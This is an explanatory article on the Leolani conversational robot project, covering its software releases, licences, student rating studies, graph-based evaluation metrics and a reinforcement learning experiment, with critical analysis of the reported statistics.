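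Báez Santamaría and colleagues compared their format with two older platforms, openEASE and Microsoft's Platform for Situated Intelligence. openEASE is a web service that stores videos of robot and human activities with descriptions of the actions, their purposes and their effects. They thought it came close to what they wanted, but it concentrated on physical actions such as handling objects, while they were interested in how words in a conversation refer to a situation. Outsiders could also reach its data only through queries. Microsoft's platform offers components for processing signals and tools for viewing and annotating them. They considered it nearly comprehensive, but objected that it didn't store interactions in a shared format that researchers could exchange independently of the platform. This was a competing team's assessment in 2021, and both platforms may have changed since.

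### What the team has released

The code is in two GitHub accounts. The older one, cltl, belongs to the whole lab, and the newer one, leolani, contains the modular platform.

| Release | What it is for | Last known state |
|---|---|---|
| cltl/pepper | The original Python 2 software for the Pepper | Archived on 4 June 2021 |
| leolani/pepper | A Python 3 version for ordinary computers | Replaced by the modular platform |
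| leolani/cltl-combot | The event bus and other shared code of the modular platform | Updated on 4 November 2025 |
| leolani/cltl-knowledgerepresentation | The knowledge graph | Updated in spring 2024 |
| leolani/cltl-backend | Microphone, camera and loudspeaker of an ordinary computer | Part of the modular platform |
| leolani/cltl-backend-naoqi | The same functions on a Pepper | Available as a development version |
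| EMISSOR | The recording format and annotation tool | Part of the modular platform |

According to the notice on CLTL's *Robot Framework* page, the original code is read-only, so it is of historical interest unless somebody copies and maintains it. The Python 3 version runs on Windows, Linux and Mac but can't control the robot.

The modular platform connects to the Pepper robot through a small web server. According to *Backend for Pepper robot*, the server streams sound from the robot's microphones, supplies camera images on request and passes text to the robot's built-in voice. It can run on the robot itself, so the rest of the software can run on another computer with a newer version of Python. Installation is still awkward because the Pepper's old version of Python may fail to download the necessary packages, in which case the user has to download them on another machine and copy them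 over.

Ecosyste.ms' *CLTL Leolani Combot* (2020) reproduces the documentation of the core repository, which the team created in October 2020. It offers three complete applications as starting points: an Eliza chatbot, an agent that gets to know people by face and name, and Leolani itself. Developers can use a template to write new components.

The core was updated in November 2025, so it was still in use shortly before the journal paper came out. Ecosyste.ms' January 2026 record of *cltl-combot* lists 129 changes by eight contributors, three stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and no forks (copies that others make to develop the code further). The lack of forks and the few stars suggest that few people outside the group use the software, though people can download and use it without starring or forking it.

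Developers can reuse individual parts of Leolani without building a whole robot. PyPI lists 14 packages from the project. The knowledge graph package accepts structured data and returns a graph, according to PyPI's *cltl-knowledgerepresentation*. It could give a different chatbot a memory if the developer supplied software to extract claims from text. EMISSOR works without a knowledge graph, and GitHub's *EMISSOR* page includes example recordings and a browser-based annotation tool. The packages for emotion recognition, mention detection and dialogue classification look less finished, since they still have the placeholder description "Template component for Leolani".

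The papers and the repositories give different licences for the code. The 2022 preprint says all of it is under Apache 2.0, and the EMISSOR paper also names an Apache licence. But the documentation of the core framework, EMISSOR, the Pepper backend and both older versions specifies the MIT licence, and Ecosyste.ms lists the same licence for the knowledge graph package, *cltl-knowledgerepresentation*. Both licences allow people to use, change and sell the software. The main practical difference is that Apache 2.0 explicitly grants patent rights, so anyone who needs those rights will need to check the licence file in each repository.

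Setting up the full platform takes some technical skill. Depending on the components, users need Java, Docker, C and Rust compilers, and GraphDB, which requires registration. Most of the repositories also require a Python version between 3.8 and 3.10. Support for 3.10 was due to end in October 2026, so the team may soon face a smaller version of the problem that ended the original code.

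## What has Leolani been shown to do in conversation?

The earliest public evidence comes from two conferences. In September 2018, Vossen gave a keynote at Text, Speech and Dialogue, a language technology conference in Brno, Czech Republic. According to the Intelligent Robotics Lab's *Our Nao robot Barathon at the keynote of the 21st International Conference* (2018), the group borrowed Barathon, a Nao humanoid smaller than the Pepper, to demonstrate its language processing. The notice doesn't describe what the robot said on stage. The best guide to what the team wanted to show is the paper Vossen and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, which includes sample dialogues about Selene from Mexico, Bram's taste in films and the rabbit that the robot took for a cat.

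Vossen and colleagues contributed a four-page paper, "Leolani: A Robot That Communicates and Learns about the Shared World", to the International Semantic Web Conference in Auckland in October 2019, a meeting for researchers who work with triples and other linked data. The paper appeared in a volume of posters, demonstrations, industry papers and "outrageous ideas". Its title shares a theme with the group's other papers that year.

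The first figures on Leolani's use came in the Moscow conference paper of May 2019, in which Vossen and colleagues reported that the robot had gathered 296 statements in 164 conversations with 26 people. It averaged fewer than two statements per conversation and about six conversations per person. The team had held the conversations to test the software and wrote that "we have not evaluated the quality", so the figures don't show how many statements matched what people had said. They planned to test how well the robot understood people and acquired knowledge, and separately whether users were satisfied and formed a relationship with it, but they still needed test data, criteria and other systems to compare it with.

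### Six conversations with students

In 2022, Báez Santamaría and colleagues collected user ratings by having three groups of students introduce themselves to Leolani in two conversations each. Each conversation was meant to last five to ten minutes or 30 to 40 turns. The researchers told the students beforehand which kinds of sentences the software could turn into triples, because its parser had a grammar of only 12 rules. They acknowledged that conversations would be "more cumbersome" with people who didn't know what the agent could understand.

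The students then rated each of the agent's turns in their own conversations, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They gave an overall score and scores for eight qualities, which the researchers took from a competition for dialogue systems. Each conversation had two to four raters.

| Quality | Average | Lowest and highest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.41 | 2.97 to 4.06 |
| Fluent | 3.19 | 2.45 to 4.13 |
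| Relevant | 2.99 | 2.25 to 3.86 |
| Correct | 2.91 | 2.20 to 3.93 |
| Semantically appropriate | 2.86 | 2.27 to 3.91 |
| Engaging | 2.61 | 1.92 to 3.12 |
| Specific | 2.47 | 2.02 to 2.94 |
| Interesting | 2.28 | 1.56 to 2.98 |
| Overall | 2.73 | 2.12 to 3.41 |

Six of the eight average ratings are below 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale, as are 31 of the 48 averages for individual conversations. Báez Santamaría and colleagues wrote that most ratings were above mid-range, which is true only if mid-range means 2.5, half the maximum score.

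The students understood Leolani better than they enjoyed talking to it, and a published extract helps explain why. When a student said "I like chatting", Leolani replied, "What types of Instance like chatting do person or Instance usually like". The response generator had inserted "Instance" and "person", which are category names in the ontology, without changing them. Later Leolani asked, "Has thomas own object?" and the student, by then copying the robot's English to keep the conversation going, answered, "I own object."

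Ratings also varied a lot between groups: one group gave its two conversations overall scores of 3.16 and 3.41, while the other two groups' scores ranged from 2.12 to 2.74. Each group rated only its own conversations, so it is impossible to tell whether the first group had better conversations or rated more generously. The students also did not rate another chatbot, so there is no baseline for the 2.73.

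The study also left out Leolani's memory of earlier meetings, its most distinctive feature. All the graphs started with the same ontology and no knowledge of individual people, so the second conversations apparently didn't build on the first.

### Counting claims

Báez Santamaría and colleagues also measured claim density, the number of claims the software extracted from a conversation divided by the number of turns. In the longest student conversation, the software extracted 27 claims in 83 turns, a density of 0.33. The turns include Leolani's own, but the claims come only from the student, so if the student had half of the turns, the software extracted about two claims for every three student turns. Density in the other five conversations ranged from 0.25 to 0.38.

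This was a good yield for a 12-rule grammar, though the students had been coached to speak in sentences it could parse. Density also includes claims regardless of whether they are correct. The software extracted fragments such as "yes-candy" and "great-that-i", as well as "object" and "experience-touch", which both apparently came from the student who was echoing the robot. The most frequent predicate was "know", mostly from people introducing themselves.

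The researchers compared the students' conversations with two chatbot conversations, one between Blenderbot and Leolani and one between Blenderbot and Eliza, and with Monica and Chandler's dialogues in the television series *Friends*. The student row below gives totals for all six student conversations.

| Conversation | Turns | Claims | Claims per turn | Software that extracted the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
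| Students and Leolani | 398 | 119 | 0.30 | Handwritten grammar |
| Blenderbot and Leolani | 298 | 6 | 0.02 | Handwritten grammar and spaCy |
| Blenderbot and Eliza | 207 | 24 | 0.12 | Handwritten grammar and spaCy |
| Monica and Chandler | 243 | 109 | 0.44 | Stanford OpenIE |

Each category had different extraction software, so the second-to-last column shouldn't be read as a ranking with human conversation at the top. Stanford OpenIE is a general tool for extracting triples from text, and it may find more of them in any dialogue than a small grammar does. It also doesn't extract perspectives, so the study recorded none for Monica and Chandler, although both have plenty of opinions. Báez Santamaría and colleagues themselves based the comparison of conversations on "using the same instrument". They could have run Stanford OpenIE on the student transcripts as well, which would have shown how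 much of the gap came from the software.

The two chatbot conversations do share an extractor, and Leolani did badly in this comparison. Blenderbot produced four times as many claims with Eliza as with Leolani, even though the conversation with Eliza was shorter. With Leolani, it got stuck repeating "I have a dog". The researchers' explanation is that Eliza asks about feelings and personal relationships, which Blenderbot's training data covered well, while Leolani's questions come from its drives and can be obscure. One conversation with each partner is little evidence, but the explanation fits the odd questions in the student extract.

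### Whether the graph can stand in for the raters

In the 2022 study, Báez Santamaría and colleagues mainly wanted to find a new way to evaluate conversations. Asking people for ratings is slow and subjective, and most automatic methods compare a reply with a reference answer, which penalises an agent for saying something original. They proposed measuring the knowledge graph built during a conversation, on the theory that effective communication produces a rich one.

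The researchers tried 62 graph metrics and kept 24, because many of the 62 measured much the same thing. Average degree and sparseness were the most strongly related to the students' ratings. Average degree is the average number of links per item in the graph. Sparseness describes how well connected the whole graph is, and the group's 2024 paper defines it as the number of links divided by the square of the number of items.

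The correlations were weak, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Average degree had a correlation of 0.18 with fluency. Sparseness had a correlation of 0.19 with the overall rating, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in overall ratings. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their conclusion that the two "highly correlate".

Their better argument is a comparison with USR, an automatic method that uses a language model to estimate how well a reply fits the preceding conversation. For six of the nine ratings, including the overall one, at least one of the two graph metrics had a stronger correlation than USR. USR's correlation with the overall rating was only 0.09. But the researchers had picked the two best of 24 graph metrics after seeing how all of them performed, and they made no such selection for USR. The 24 metrics and nine ratings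 form 216 pairs, some of which will show a small correlation by chance.

Báez Santamaría and colleagues say that ratings rise when sparseness falls, which should give a negative correlation, but they report a positive one. They also report a positive correlation between average degree and fluency, yet one of the two most fluent conversations had the lowest average degree.

Six conversations from three groups are too few to settle this. The students rated individual turns, which gives more than six data points, but turns from one conversation have the same speakers and raters. A fair test would require choosing the two metrics in advance and applying them to new conversations. The researchers planned to validate the metrics on standard datasets.

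The metrics look more useful for diagnosis. For example, the ratio of mentions to claims rises when speakers repeat themselves, and it rose most steeply when Blenderbot kept mentioning its dog. A researcher can trace a high ratio to the repeated claim and see what went wrong, which isn't possible with an average rating of 2.7.

### Learning what to ask

In her 2024 research plan, Báez Santamaría divided her doctoral work into three problems: how an agent stores knowledge, how it judges the quality of that knowledge, and how it gets more. She used graph metrics to judge quality, and then to help the agent get more knowledge. A metric that measures the quality of the agent's knowledge can also serve as a goal, and the agent can learn which kinds of response move it towards that goal.

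Baez Santamaria and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually chooses those with higher rewards more often. The actions were the handwritten patterns behind Leolani's thoughts. At each turn, a neural network first chose a type of pattern, such as a gap or a conflict, and then scored the specific cases by the kinds of things they involved, so what it learned from asking about one person's city could carry over to other people and cities.

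The reward was the relative change in a metric from one turn to the next. Suppose the goal is to have more triples. If the partner's answer takes the graph from 4,000 triples to 4,100, the reward is 4,100 / 4,000 − 1, or 0.025. (The published formula has the fraction the other way up, which would punish growth, but the surrounding text treats growth as progress.)

The experiment used databases instead of people as conversation partners. They held facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels, such as their looks, spells and belongings. The agent sent its chosen pattern as a SPARQL query, and the simulated user replied in triples. If it had no answer, it returned a random fact. The exchanges contained no spoken or typed sentences, and the English examples in the paper, such as "What color is Ginny's hair", illustrate what the patterns would mean. Leaving out language let the researchers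 study the choice of pattern without errors from speech recognition or parsing, but it also meant that they did not test the part of the system that had performed worst with the students.

Each agent trained for eight conversations of 20 turns. It took half of the turns, so it had 80 chances to update its policy, the learned rule for choosing a response. The researchers emptied its memory after every second conversation and ran each setting three times.

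The agents learned a stable policy for five of the eight goals tested: the number of triples, the average number of items of each type, average degree, sparseness and shortest path (how many links separate items in the graph). They did not learn a stable policy for the share of triples that are claims, the number of perspectives per claim or the number of conflicts per claim, which were used to measure completeness, diversity and correctness respectively. These three include the two goals closest to Leolani's original purpose of dealing with disagreement.

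The five successful goals produced different behaviour. An agent rewarded for average degree tended to bring up known facts to get the user's opinion, and to pass judgment on whether it trusted the user. Agents rewarded for the number of triples or for the number of items per type avoided such judgments and asked more questions. When the researchers switched to users with incomplete or faulty knowledge, rewards fell for every goal. The agent rewarded for items per type lost more than the one rewarded for average degree, because more of its questions went unanswered.

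It is less clear whether the training helped agents reach their goals. In a final test of one ten-turn conversation, none of the five agents had the highest value on the metric it had trained on. The agent rewarded for collecting triples finished with 4,197 triples, while the one rewarded for average degree had 4,222. All five finished with between 4,076 and 4,222, so the choice of goal made little difference to how much they learned. The researchers reported no result for an agent choosing at random, as the 2019 software did when it had too many options, so the experiment can't show that learning improved on the older method.

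Baez Santamaria and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They note that training may become difficult as the graph grows, because nothing limits its size or structure. Their terms for the quality of knowledge, they add, may be too coarse for a field such as epistemology. They also warn that an agent built to get information out of people could threaten the privacy of vulnerable users.

### User studies since then

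In another study the group published in 2024, people talked to a robot controlled by a hidden person, a technique called the "Wizard of Oz" method, rather than by Leolani's software. They played the picture game that Kruijt used for his research on shared nicknames. Both players see the same characters in different orders, and over six rounds each has to find out where the characters stand in the other's picture. The data, which the project released as Leolani's *The SPOTTER Framework*, cover 21 participants who played in Dutch, seven with an early version of the game and 14 with a revised one. Because a person controlled the robot, the recordings are evidence of how people talk to a robot they think is autonomous, not of how well Leolani understands them. Kruijt later used his own custom-built methods, and VU Amsterdam's account of his results doesn't mention Leolani's memory.

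The plan for "Alice meets Leolani" included longer-term studies, but VU Amsterdam's record of the finished project lists no results. The project ended on 31 December 2024, as did the group's other main source of funding for this work, described in VU Amsterdam's *Make Robots Talk and Think*. No available evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the complete Leolani system in conversation with people, with or without a large language model, or to follow its users over weeks or months.

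The latest ratings of the full agent are from 2022 and apply to an old version. Báez Santamaría's 2024 plan lists five programs for extracting triples, the newest of which prompts Llama 3, a large language model from Meta. A language model could also turn "Has thomas own object?" into normal English. Both changes would probably raise the ratings, but the plan doesn't include a new test with users.

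A study of another laboratory's robot has since provided some evidence that people relate better to a robot that remembers them, as Leolani's design assumes. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) added a memory of past conversations to Kim, a humanoid robot head that uses a large language model. Kim's software selects earlier exchanges by their similarity to the current one and by a measure of memory strength, then adds them to the model's prompt. In an online study, 43 people watched videos of the robot with and without this memory, a comparison that the 2022 evaluation lacked. They rated the robot with memory as more sociable (by 0.60 standard deviations) and more trustworthy (by 0.62). However, the participants judged videos rather than talking to a robot that remembered their own lives, and Kim's memory works differently from Leolani's graph.
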